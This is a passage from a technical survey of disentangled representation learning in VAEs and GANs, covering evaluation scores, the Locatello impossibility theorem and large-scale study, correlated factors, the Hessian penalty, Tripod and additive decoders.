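Higgins and colleagues compared models by varying one latent unit at a time and inspecting the resulting images. On photographs of celebrities, a β-VAE with β = 250 had separate units for head angle, emotion and hairstyle, while an ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. On computer-generated faces, a β-VAE with β = 20 covered a wider range of head angles than the other models. They used β = 5 for chairs.

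They also proposed scoring a model by how accurately a linear classifier can identify the one factor that pairs of pictures share. The classifier's input is how much each unit differs, on average, within these pairs. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% on dSprites, with shape excluded, even though it did not encode rotation at all. The classifier could identify rotation as the shared factor whenever the units for all the other factors differed. Kim and Mnih therefore designed the FactorVAE score, described in the InfoGAN section.

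On that score, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on dSprites and the β-VAE about 0.73, over ten random seeds. Both were at their best settings, with a reconstruction error of about 45. Both found position and scale but were less successful with rotation and shape. On Shapes3D, the best models of both kinds scored 1.00, but many runs failed to separate shape from scale.

The DIP-VAE paper used the SAP score, which is the difference between how well the best and second-best units predict a factor, averaged over the factors. Its dSprites results show how much reconstruction quality each method loses.

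| Model | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, λ₁ = 10 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 5 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 500 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

Covariance matching improved on the ordinary VAE's score with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but a score above 0.5 still required an error more than four times as high. The trade-off was much better on photographs of celebrities, where DIP-VAE-I came within 1% of the SAP score of a β-VAE with β = 32. DIP-VAE-I's error was 0.090, compared with 0.157 for the β-VAE and 0.088 for the ordinary VAE.

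Chen and colleagues measured disentanglement with the mutual information gap. On dSprites and on computer-generated faces with known head angle, elevation and lighting, the β-TCVAE had the highest median score of the methods they compared. Scores varied a lot between runs, and about half of the β-TCVAE's runs could still score poorly. Locatello and colleagues later found that random seeds and hyperparameters affected results more than the choice of method did.

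### The penalties and the two codes

For Gaussian units, total correlation has an exact formula, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses to check estimates. With two units of variance v1 and v2 and covariance c, it is

TC = ½ · ln [ v1 · v2 / (v1 · v2 − c²) ].

The table applies the penalties to the disc, ignoring encoder noise and giving each factor a variance of one.

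| Factors | TC, aligned | TC, rotated | Covariance, aligned | Covariance, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, uniform | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.8 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

When the factors are independent Gaussians, no penalty on dependence can distinguish between the two codes. If a β-VAE still finds the aligned one, something else must be responsible. Burgess and colleagues suggested that the encoder's independent noise plays a part. The section on orthogonal Jacobians discusses this idea.

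If the factors are uniform instead, the rotated units are dependent. When u1 is at its maximum, for example, the disc is as large and as far to the right as possible, so u2 must be zero. The total correlation of the rotated units is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats, so with γ = 40 the penalty is 12 nats per picture higher for the rotated code. A sixth of the shuffled codes fall outside the diamond that contains the real ones, where a discriminator can easily identify them.

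The DIP-VAE does not penalise this dependence because the rotated units are still uncorrelated. Kumar and colleagues sometimes added a penalty on third-order moments, but these moments are also zero for both codes because the distribution is symmetric.

The total correlation penalty excludes the plain rotation of uniform factors but still allows some mixtures. The encoder can transform each factor into a Gaussian and then rotate the result, which keeps the total correlation at zero. The VAE's dimension-wise term encourages this transformation because it favours Gaussian-distributed units.

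### When the true factors are correlated

If large discs tend to appear on the right, with a correlation of 0.8, all these penalties favour the wrong code, because the aligned units are correlated while the rotated units, which follow the sum and the difference of the factors, are not. The energy argument of Dorrell and colleagues still favours the aligned code, as long as every combination of extreme values occurs.

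Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version of this problem. A VAE's prior treats the units as independent, so a generator with an aligned code would produce combinations of factors in the wrong proportions, such as too many small discs on the right. If some smooth, invertible mapping turns the correlated factors into independent units, the model can match the data distribution, but only with an entangled code.

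They tested this by training 4,260 models. In one data set, based on Shapes3D, they made object size depend on viewing angle. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both DIP-VAEs and the rising-capacity model, with six settings and five seeds each, and measured how hard it was to separate the two factors using the units. The average score for this pair was 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 with weak correlation and 0.38 with the strongest. Under the strongest correlation, the median for other pairs was 0.09. The effect was smaller on dSprites, where the correlated pair scored 0.17 and the others 0.13.

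When the correlation was strong, the models typically learned one unit that followed the main trend and another that followed deviations from it, as in the rotated code. Overall disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem, because they average over all the factors. In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, however, the β-TCVAE could still separate two correlated factors of computer-generated faces, though less reliably. But every combination of the two factors occurred in that test, and the most common was only four times as common as the rarest.

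The mixed codes were still useful, since one model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in its training data. Träuble and colleagues also removed much of the mixing by using 100 labelled pictures to fit a linear correction to the two mixed units, which reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. When they instead trained models on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor, without specifying which one, the models often achieved perfect DCI disentanglement.

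*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that minimising the mutual information between parts of a code fails when the factors are correlated, even with full supervision. It proposes conditional independence instead, which lets the parts depend on each other overall, as the factors do.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, worked out the cost of independence when the factors are known and the code can undergo any invertible linear transformation. For the disc with a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give these results:

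- With no constraint on dependence, each unit can have a correlation of 1 with its own factor.
- If the units must be uncorrelated, the best possible correlation is 0.89, and each unit also has a correlation of 0.45 with the other factor.
- If each unit must have no correlation with the other factor, its correlation with its own drops to 0.6.

Independence is even less suitable when one factor causes another. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, give the example of a pendulum whose angle determines the position of its shadow. They prove that a mixed code can make two causally linked factors look independent. For instance, one unit could store the angle and another only the shadow's deviation from the position the angle predicts. An independence penalty would favour this code, even though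 no unit represents the shadow's position. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, therefore drop independence from the definition of a factor and require instead that each factor change the output in its own direction.

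## A comparison of 12,000 trained models and the impossibility theorem

When the factors are independent Gaussians, the penalties of the β-VAE family have the same value for the aligned and rotated codes. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this problem extends beyond those penalties and beyond Gaussian factors. They also trained more than 12,000 models to see how well the methods work in practice.

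### The theorem

The theorem concerns two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f that convert the factors s into a different code f(s) with these properties:

- The code f(s) has the same distribution as s.
- Every unit of f(s) depends on every factor. In symbols, ∂fi/∂sj is nonzero for all i and j at almost every point.

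If the generator can be any function, it can undo f before it produces the picture. A model with the code f(s) can therefore produce the same pictures, with the same probabilities, as a model with the code s, so no amount of data can distinguish between the two.

The proof is short when the disc's position and size are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

p(s1, s2) = (1/2π) · e^(−(s1² + s2²)/2),

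which depends only on the distance from the origin. The rotated code keeps that distance, because

u1² + u2² = ((s1 + s2)² + (s1 − s2)²)/2 = s1² + s2²,

and it does not stretch or shrink areas. So u1 and u2 are independent standard Gaussians too. Now let G be the generator that draws a disc from (s1, s2), and define

G′(u1, u2) = G((u1 + u2)/√2, (u1 − u2)/√2).

If we feed independent standard Gaussians to G and to G′, the two sets of pictures have the same distribution. The factors behind G are position and size, while those behind G′ are their scaled sum and difference. A training method that uses only the pictures has to treat both sets alike, so the code it learns must mix the factors behind at least one of G and G′. Other rotation angles, such as 10 or 30 degrees, would work as well as 45, so there are infinitely many such codes.

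For other distributions, the proof converts the factors to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back. The table shows these steps for two discs when both factors are uniform between −1 and 1.

| Step | Disc A | Disc B |
|---|---|---|
| Position and size | (0.5, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Share of discs with a lower value | (0.75, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.95) |
| Gaussian values with the same shares below them | (0.67, 0) | (1.64, 1.64) |
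| After the rotation | (0.48, 0.48) | (2.33, 0) |
| Converted back to the uniform scale | (0.37, 0.37) | (0.98, 0) |

Unlike a plain rotation, these steps leave the codes spread evenly over the original square, so the mixing does not change a total correlation penalty. With more than two factors, the proof replaces the rotation with a reflection whose matrix has no zero entries.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture. If the mixture is linear, the signals can be recovered as long as they are not Gaussian. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit way to build codes in which every unit mixes every factor.

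### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out success on real pictures, because it covers all possible generators, whereas a particular network learns some functions much more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model must be biased towards one code among those that fit the data equally well, and the data must be such that this code is the right one.

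The energy argument from the section on non-negative neurons shows why both are necessary. A limit on energy favours the aligned code if the discs' positions and sizes fill a square, but the rotated code if they fill a diamond. For someone who regards position and size as the factors, the same model bias is therefore right for the first data set and wrong for the second. The section on orthogonal Jacobians discusses an assumption about the generator under which the data determine the factors.

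Strictly, the theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent ones.

### The experiment

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: the β-VAE, its version with a rising capacity target, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both forms of DIP-VAE. For each method, they chose six regularisation strengths in advance. The β-VAE's β, for instance, ran from 1 to 16. They trained every combination with 50 random seeds, which makes 1,800 models per data set and 12,600 for all seven. The computation would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

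Four of the data sets were versions of dSprites: the original, one with coloured shapes, one with a noisy background and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. The others were Shapes3D, Cars3D (drawings of cars) and SmallNORB (pictures of toys). All the models had ten latent units and the same convolutional architecture and training settings, so differences between methods came from the objective.

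This uniformity makes the comparison fair but also limits it, because a method might have done better with another architecture or other regularisation strengths. Most of the images were synthetic, and their factors were few, discrete, independent and uniformly distributed, which is about as favourable as conditions could be for these methods.

### Seeds mattered more than methods

Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each model's disentanglement score from its training settings. The method alone explained 37% of the variance on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor regularisation strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good strength, and no method was consistently the best.

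Locatello and colleagues later extended the study to over 14,000 models by adding a seventh score and the MPI3D data set, which shows a robotic arm. In this version the averages rise to 43% and 64%, but the individual figures vary widely. For DCI disentanglement, the method alone explained 21% of the variance on Shapes3D and 73% on SmallNORB. So the choice of method matters a great deal on some data sets, but when a paper reports only a few runs on one data set, an apparent improvement can easily be due to luck.

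Locatello and colleagues also checked whether the penalties worked as designed. They fitted a Gaussian to each model's codes for 10,000 pictures and calculated its total correlation. As the penalty became stronger, the sampled units generally became less correlated, but the encoder's means generally became more correlated, most clearly in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly, kept their correlation consistently low. A likely reason for the difference between samples and means is that a stronger penalty makes the encoder noisier, and noise can hide correlation, as in the previous section's example.

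### Scores that disagree

The original study used six scores, and all except modularity tended to rank models similarly. The agreement was strong on most versions of dSprites but only mild on the other data sets.

Locatello and colleagues show that two disentanglement scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. They compared a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on Shapes3D, that looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied their units one at a time. The FactorVAE had the higher mutual information gap, 0.66 against 0.33, but the DIP-VAE-I had the higher DCI disentanglement, 0.94 against 0.77.

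The scores disagree partly because they measure different properties. The mutual information gap and the SAP score penalise a factor that is spread over several units, while DCI disentanglement penalises a unit that responds to several factors. For example, position and size might each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, with one unit storing 4 · size + position and a second storing nothing. The first unit identifies both factors exactly, so the mutual information gap is a perfect 1, but DCI disentanglement is 0. If two units each store position and a third stores size, DCI disentanglement is 1, but the mutual information gap is 0.5 because the first two are equally informative about position.

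Rankings also depended on how a score estimates the relation between units and factors. Mutual information, decision trees and linear classifiers sometimes gave different results for which factors a model had mixed. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both decision trees and mutual information. They found the scores stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less so with 100.

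That need for labels limits where researchers can measure disentanglement. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition often applies only to toy data sets with predefined factors. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, built a benchmark of six video, audio and time-series data sets. For video, a vision-language model can propose the factors and judge which ones changed, so nobody has to label them by hand. They also automated the matching of units to factors, which raised one model's score on a test with generated samples from 0.67 to 0.71. The model had not changed, so part of a score can reflect how carefully someone evaluated the model.

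### Choosing a good model without labels

Because results depend so much on the random seed, a user has to identify which runs succeeded. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective or the total correlation could do this without labels, but none reliably predicted disentanglement. They also found no general rule for setting the regularisation strength.

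They then tested whether labels for one data set could help with another. They chose the method and strength that scored best on one data set, then compared a model with those settings and a random seed to a model chosen entirely at random. The table shows how often the first model did at least as well.

| Score for the comparison | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| The score that guided the choice | 80.7% | 59.3% |
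| A different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A random choice would succeed slightly more than half the time, since ties count as successes. Settings therefore transferred poorly, and the only consistent exception was between the original and coloured versions of dSprites. Even when settings do transfer, a user cannot tell from them which seeds worked.

Locatello and colleagues mention a later proposal by Duan and colleagues to select settings by their stability. Lin and colleagues' method from the InfoGAN section is similar, and picks the model whose code agrees best with the others. Selection by agreement assumes that successful runs resemble one another more than failed runs do. This assumption could fail when factors are correlated, because all the models may then learn the same mixed code.

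### Does disentanglement help with later tasks?

Researchers had expected a disentangled code to make later tasks learnable from fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each code, then divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably raise this ratio. They correlated with higher accuracy on the dSprites data sets and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but they may partly measure how much information a code contains.

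The ratio is an awkward measure of efficiency because a code that gives 30% accuracy with any number of examples scores a perfect 1, while one that improves from 60% to 90% scores 0.67. Locatello and colleagues did find an advantage on Shapes3D when the classifier was an ensemble of decision trees. This may be because a tree splits on one unit at a time, which suits the aligned code, whereas a linear classifier can undo a rotation. Chi and colleagues used the same ratio and type of classifier in 2026. On Shapes3D, their method kept 89.0% of its accuracy with 100 examples, and DyGA kept 86.3%. These figures compare whole methods, so they do not show that disentanglement caused the difference.

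The best evidence of a benefit comes from a harder task. For *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) made puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One to three factors stay constant along each row, and the solver chooses the missing picture from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders with the same six methods, then 3,600 reasoning networks that used their codes.

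In the first 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled codes solved more puzzles. The FactorVAE score predicted accuracy well, while the mutual information gap and SAP score predicted it weakly. A plausible reason for the benefit is that a network can check whether a row of discs keeps the same position by comparing a single unit of the aligned code, but must first combine two units of the rotated code.

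By 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error was a better predictor. Van Steenkiste and colleagues describe the early stage as a few-sample regime, but each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000 puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with codes learned from pairs of pictures and also found a benefit only at low sample sizes. Disentanglement seems to speed up learning on tasks that involve comparing individual factors, but models without it catch up with enough training.

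### New combinations of familiar factors

Researchers also hoped that a model with separate units for position and size could generate combinations it had never seen. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this by leaving some combinations of factors out of the training data from dSprites and Shapes3D. They trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with widely varying degrees of disentanglement. They also trained a decoder that received the true factors directly, so its code was perfectly disentangled.

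All the models succeeded when the training data lacked one narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner. All of them failed when the data lacked every square on the right-hand side, although it included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Even the decoder given the true factors failed. Less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew a similar shape that had appeared there in the training data. Montero and colleagues concluded that the models rely on overall similarity to the training pictures.

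Reconstruction may put too little pressure on a model to combine factors, so they designed a task that requires it. The model is given two pictures and must change one factor of the first to match the second. It learned a highly disentangled code, but when a whole range of combinations was missing from the training data, its test loss was 346, compared with 50 in training. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) cites a study by Schott and colleagues, which tested 17 learning approaches, as further evidence against the hoped-for benefit of disentanglement.

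Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, examined why a perfectly disentangled code does not ensure that a decoder can generalise to new combinations. Their decoder received the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a blurred spot through separate neurons and had to draw the spot. The training data left out all spots near the centre but included each of their coordinates in other combinations. When given the coordinates of a central spot, the decoder drew several spots at once, roughly the sum of training pictures that matched one coordinate or the other.

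The decoder mixed the coordinates more with each layer, even though they were separate in the code. Generalisation improved greatly when Liang and colleagues forced the network to represent each coordinate separately in pixel space, either through its architecture and regularisation or through specially chosen training pictures. A decoder therefore has to learn how to combine the factors even when the code is disentangled.

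*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) addresses the reverse question of what a model's representation must look like if the model generalises to new combinations. Its answer is that the representation must be linear and orthogonal. This is compatible with the failures above, since a necessary property need not be sufficient. The requirement is also weaker than disentanglement, because the rotated code is linear and orthogonal too.

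The training data can also affect disentanglement. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025), a greater variety of colours made representations more disentangled for a shape task but less disentangled for a colour task.

### Adding information

Many researchers accept the theorem and give the model extra information. If two discs differ only in position, the aligned code changes in one unit and the rotated code changes in both, so pairs of pictures can reveal which code is right. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* uses pairs without labels for the factors they share, and the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) cites it as showing that weak supervision is enough. Other methods rely on knowing part of the variation. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*,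 separate factors common to several conditions, such as different patients or treatments, from factors specific to one condition. Rogers, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *What We Don't C*, start with a trained VAE and learn an invertible mapping of its code that suppresses features they already know. Suppressing the class, redness and greenness of coloured digits revealed a gradient in blueness that had been hard to see in the original code. They do not try to give each feature its own unit.

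## The Hessian penalty: removing interactions between latent units

The impossibility theorem applies when the generator can be any function, so one way around it is to restrict the generator. Peebles and colleagues did this in 2020 by penalising interactions between latent units, so that the effect of changing one unit would not depend on the values of the others.

In the Hessian of a single output G, the off-diagonal entry Hij measures this dependence between units i and j. The Hessian penalty is the sum of the squares of these entries:

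L = Σ Hij², over all i ≠ j.

The penalty excludes the diagonal entries, so a unit's effect may still vary with its own value. For example, G = z1³ + z2 has a penalty of zero.

An image generator has thousands of outputs, each with its own Hessian. Peebles and colleagues calculate the sum for every output and use the largest as the penalty. They also tried the average and found the maximum sometimes had a stronger effect, but did not compare the two thoroughly. The generator minimises its ordinary GAN loss plus a weight λ times the penalty.

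### Random signs instead of a Hessian

Calculating all these Hessians at every training step would be slow. Peebles and colleagues avoid it with an estimator that goes back to Hutchinson. They draw a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consider

vᵀHv = Σ Hij · vi · vj.

A diagonal term is Hii · vi², which equals Hii whatever the sign of vi. Only the off-diagonal terms change from one draw to the next, and

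Var(vᵀHv) = 2 · Σ Hij², over all i ≠ j.

The quantity vᵀHv is the second derivative of G along v, which three runs of the generator can approximate:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε².

Peebles and colleagues used ε = 0.1. ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but the approximation still works because a step of this size can cross from one piece to another.

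For G = z1 · z2, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are both 1. If v = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the bracket comes to 0.02, and dividing by 0.01 gives +2. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give −2. The two values are equally likely, so the variance is 4, which is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries (1 + 1). For G = z1² + z2², every v gives 4, so the variance is zero.

The experiments used only two random vectors per step, so the estimate is right on average but very noisy. For z1 · z2, half of all pairs of vectors give equal values and an estimate of 0, and the other half give an estimate of 8.

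### Experiments with ProGAN and BigGAN

Most of the experiments used a ProGAN with 12 latent units that generated 128 by 128 pixel images. Peebles and colleagues applied the penalty to the activations of the first ten of the network's thirteen convolutions, not to the pixels. Adding the penalty to an already trained ProGAN often worked at least as well as training with it from scratch, but they had to phase it in over at least 100,000 steps because the generator sometimes collapsed otherwise.

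On the mixture of shoes and edge drawings from the InfoGAN section, one unit consistently turned drawings into shoes when its value reached zero. Raising it further changed the shoe's colour and style but not its shape, so the unit controlled more than the change from drawing to shoe.

The other data sets were versions of CLEVR, which consists of computer-drawn scenes of simple solid objects. CLEVR-Simple has four factors (colour, shape and two coordinates), CLEVR-1FOV has one, and CLEVR-Complex has two objects with five factors each. To find out which units the generator used, Peebles and colleagues measured how much the pixels varied when one unit changed and the others stayed fixed. With the penalty, six of the 12 units were active on CLEVR-Simple and one on CLEVR-1FOV. Without it, all 12 had a fairly similar influence on the pixels for both data sets.

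Six units for four factors is close to one unit per factor, but if each unit controls only one factor, at least one factor must be spread over several units. CLEVR-Complex was harder to disentangle. One unit changed the colours of both objects together, although they are independent in the data. Another moved the left-hand object up and down but sometimes changed its colour slightly.

The main measure was perceptual path length, which is how much a picture changes, on a scale of visual similarity, after a small step from one random code towards another. FID measures image quality, and lower is better for both. The table compares the original ProGAN with the version fine-tuned using the penalty. CLEVR-U is CLEVR-Simple with only three latent units.

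| Data set | Path length, original | Path length, with penalty | FID, original | FID, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and shoes | 1,810 | 554 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| CLEVR-Simple | 61.5 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| CLEVR-Complex | 92.8 | 74.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| CLEVR-U | 720 | 61.6 | 3.2 | 26.8 |
| CLEVR-1FOV | 35.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

Path length fell on every data set, but image quality usually fell too. However, path length measures smoothness and cannot identify the latent axes. With Gaussian codes, rotating the code by 45 degrees before it enters the generator leaves path length unchanged.

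Peebles and colleagues also checked the Hessians of individual pixels. The share of Hessians with their largest entry on the diagonal rose from 66% to 81% on the shoe data and from 70% to 86% on CLEVR-Simple. The penalty therefore reduces interactions even in pixels it does not act on directly. But the paper does not score the units against the true factors, although these are known for CLEVR, so the evidence that the units follow separate factors comes from looking at images.

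Peebles and colleagues also experimented with BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet photographs. They left the generator unchanged and learned a set of perpendicular directions in its latent space, choosing those that interacted least. For golden retrievers and churches, some directions controlled rotation, zoom or colour, though extreme zooms sometimes changed the background as well. Some of BigGAN's original units controlled lighting and background removal better than any of the learned directions did.

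### Which code the penalty prefers

If every pixel is a weighted sum of the latent units, all its second derivatives are zero. A linear generator therefore has a penalty of zero with the aligned code, the rotated code or any other linear mixture of the factors. The penalty can favour one set of axes over another only where the generator is nonlinear.

Even then, the penalty may favour the wrong axes. Suppose the image shows a white bar on a single row of pixels instead of a disc, and s1 sets the bar's centre and s2 its half-width, in the same units. The right edge then moves with s1 + s2 and the left edge with s1 − s2. The image is a row that is white up to the right edge minus a row that is white up to the left edge. Each pixel is therefore a function of u1 plus a function of u2, so the rotated code has a penalty of zero. The aligned code has a nonzero penalty because the effect of moving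 the bar on a pixel near a blurred edge depends on the bar's width.

The result for the disc is similar. The aligned code has units for position and size, while each unit in the rotated code moves one side of the disc. If the position and radius vary by the same number of pixels and the disc's edge is narrow and slightly blurred, the highest penalty for any pixel is about four times as large under the aligned code. The Hessian penalty would therefore favour the rotated code.

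A generator that ignores its code also has a penalty of zero. The discriminator prevents complete collapse, because identical pictures are easy to distinguish from real data. But if the generator ignores one unit, every Hessian entry involving that unit becomes zero, and this raises the adversarial loss very little if the other units can still produce all the variety in the data. Peebles and colleagues suggest this as an informal explanation for the inactive units on CLEVR. A low count of active units is therefore weak evidence that the remaining ones are disentangled.

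The generator can also reduce the penalty by shrinking the penalised activations, which later layers can enlarge again. When Peebles and colleagues penalised only early layers, the penalty fell substantially with no apparent effect on disentanglement. Penalising deeper layers too, directly after normalisation steps that fix the scale of the activations, reduced the problem.

### Tripod: a version for autoencoders

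Rescaling is a bigger problem in an autoencoder, where the encoder chooses the scale of the code. Suppose a decoder computes z1 · z2. If the encoder makes both units ten times larger, the decoder can compute z1 · z2 / 100 and draw the same picture, but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, replaced the penalty with a ratio:

Σ (Hij · σi · σj)² over i ≠ j, divided by Σ (Hij · σi · σj)² over all i and j,

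where σi is the standard deviation of unit i. They proved that rescaling any unit or output leaves this ratio unchanged. For z1 · z2 it is always 1, and for z1² + z1 · z2 with standard deviations of 1 it is 2/6, or one third. To estimate the numerator, they multiply the random signs by the standard deviations. For the denominator, they replace the signs with Gaussian values, which makes the diagonal entries contribute to the variance too.

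Tripod combines this ratio with a total correlation penalty and a code in which each unit can take only 12 values. Hsu and colleagues tested it on four data sets with known, independent factors, including Shapes3D and MPI3D, and gave it twice as many units as factors.

| Model | Average DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.44 |
| Tripod with the original Hessian penalty and older versions of its other parts | 0.57 |
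| Tripod | 0.64 |
| Tripod without a Hessian penalty | 0.56 |
| Tripod without the total correlation penalty | 0.60 |
| Tripod with 144 values per unit instead of 12 | 0.51 |

The normalised penalty clearly helps, though limiting each unit to a few values helps more. These averages come from three runs per data set, and Hsu and colleagues reported each run at the point in training where its modularity score was best. Choosing that point requires the true factors, so a user without labels might get worse results. Estimating the ratio also made each training step take about 2.5 times as long.

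The original penalty discouraged the autoencoder from switching units off, the opposite of its effect in ProGAN. To switch a unit off gradually, the encoder shrinks the unit's range, and the decoder must then respond more sharply to each change in the unit, which increases the second derivatives and therefore the penalty. The normalised version removes this obstacle, so Tripod spread each factor over fewer units.

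Tripod's scores were the best reported when it appeared. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) has since reported state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic data by training an ordinary autoencoder and then applying independent component analysis to its code. This suggests that disentangling such data may not require a penalty on the decoder.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes the Hessian penalty in a comparison of derivative penalties, but its own method favours sparse dependencies between latent units and outputs. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) cites the Hessian penalty as a related method but penalises first derivatives instead.

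### Additive decoders

Peebles and colleagues gave no proof that removing interactions recovers the factors. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, supplied one for generators without any interactions. They first proved that the off-diagonal entries are zero for every code and every output exactly when the generator is additive:

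G(z) = f1(z1) + f2(z2) + … .

If the Hessian of G is diagonal everywhere, the output image is a sum of terms that each depend on a single latent unit. With two units, a zero off-diagonal entry means that ∂G/∂z1 does not depend on z2. Integrating it over z1 therefore gives a function of z1 alone, plus a remainder that can depend only on z2.

Whether factors interact therefore depends on the scale on which the output is measured. For example, the brightness of a surface may be the strength of the light times the share of it that the surface reflects. These two factors interact in brightness, but not in its logarithm, which is the sum of their logarithms. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that their results still apply if we know such a transformation and apply it to the data first.

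Their theorem guarantees that each learned unit is an invertible function of exactly one factor, under these conditions:

- The true generator is additive and smooth, and different factor values always produce different pictures.
- The learned decoder is additive and smooth too, has the right number of units, and reconstructs all the training data exactly.
- The true generator is sufficiently nonlinear. At every code, the first and second derivatives of all the component pictures must be linearly independent.
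- The combinations of factors in the training data form a connected region, and each component picture, true or learned, determines the value of its unit.

The third condition excludes linear generators, whose second derivatives are all zero. The theorem does not require independent factors, so it still applies when they are correlated, a case in which a total correlation penalty can favour the wrong code. The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result because a generator that undoes a mixed code would generally not be additive.

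For a blurred bar, the factors that meet these conditions are the positions of its two edges. An additive decoder would recover these edge positions instead of the bar's position and width, so the theorem identifies the factors a person has in mind only if those factors are additive.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested additive decoders on pictures of two balls that moved only up and down. They left every picture with both balls in the upper half out of the training data. Over ten runs, the average rank correlation between units and true heights was 0.92 with an additive decoder and 0.71 with an ordinary one. The additive decoder could also draw both balls in the upper half.

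They proved that, under the same conditions, an additive decoder that has seen each value separately can draw any combination of them correctly. In the experiments by Montero and colleagues in the previous section, even a decoder that received the true factors failed to do this. An additive decoder avoids this failure because it can only draw a new combination as the sum of its parts.

The theorem also covers blocks of units. In a second experiment, the balls moved in two dimensions, and each had a block of two units. The additive decoder separated the balls much better than the ordinary one, even when the balls' positions were dependent. However, the horizontal and vertical coordinates may still be mixed within a block.

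Additivity severely restricts which pictures can be represented. If one ball passes in front of another, the visible part of the second depends on where the first is, and a sum of two separate pictures cannot represent that. Lachapelle and colleagues removed such pictures from the second experiment. Two identical balls also break the theorem's conditions, because swapping them changes the factors but not the picture.

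Lachapelle and colleagues describe their theorem as a rigorous explanation of the Hessian penalty's success on CLEVR. This claim is too strong, because Peebles and colleagues' experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions. Their penalty was low but not zero, and they applied it to hidden activations. Even if these activations were additive, the nonlinear layers after them could make the latent units interact in the pixels.

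### Interaction asymmetry

Objects in real scenes cast shadows on one another and appear in one another's reflections, so removing all interactions is too strict. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) propose that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front half of a car cannot move without the back half, but the car can move without changing the street.

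They measure the complexity of an interaction by its order:

- Order 0: the two units never affect the same pixel at the same time.
- At most order 1: they may affect the same pixel, but their mixed second derivative is zero, as in an additive decoder.
- At most order 2: the mixed second derivative may be nonzero, but every third derivative that involves both units is zero. The product z1 · z2 is allowed.

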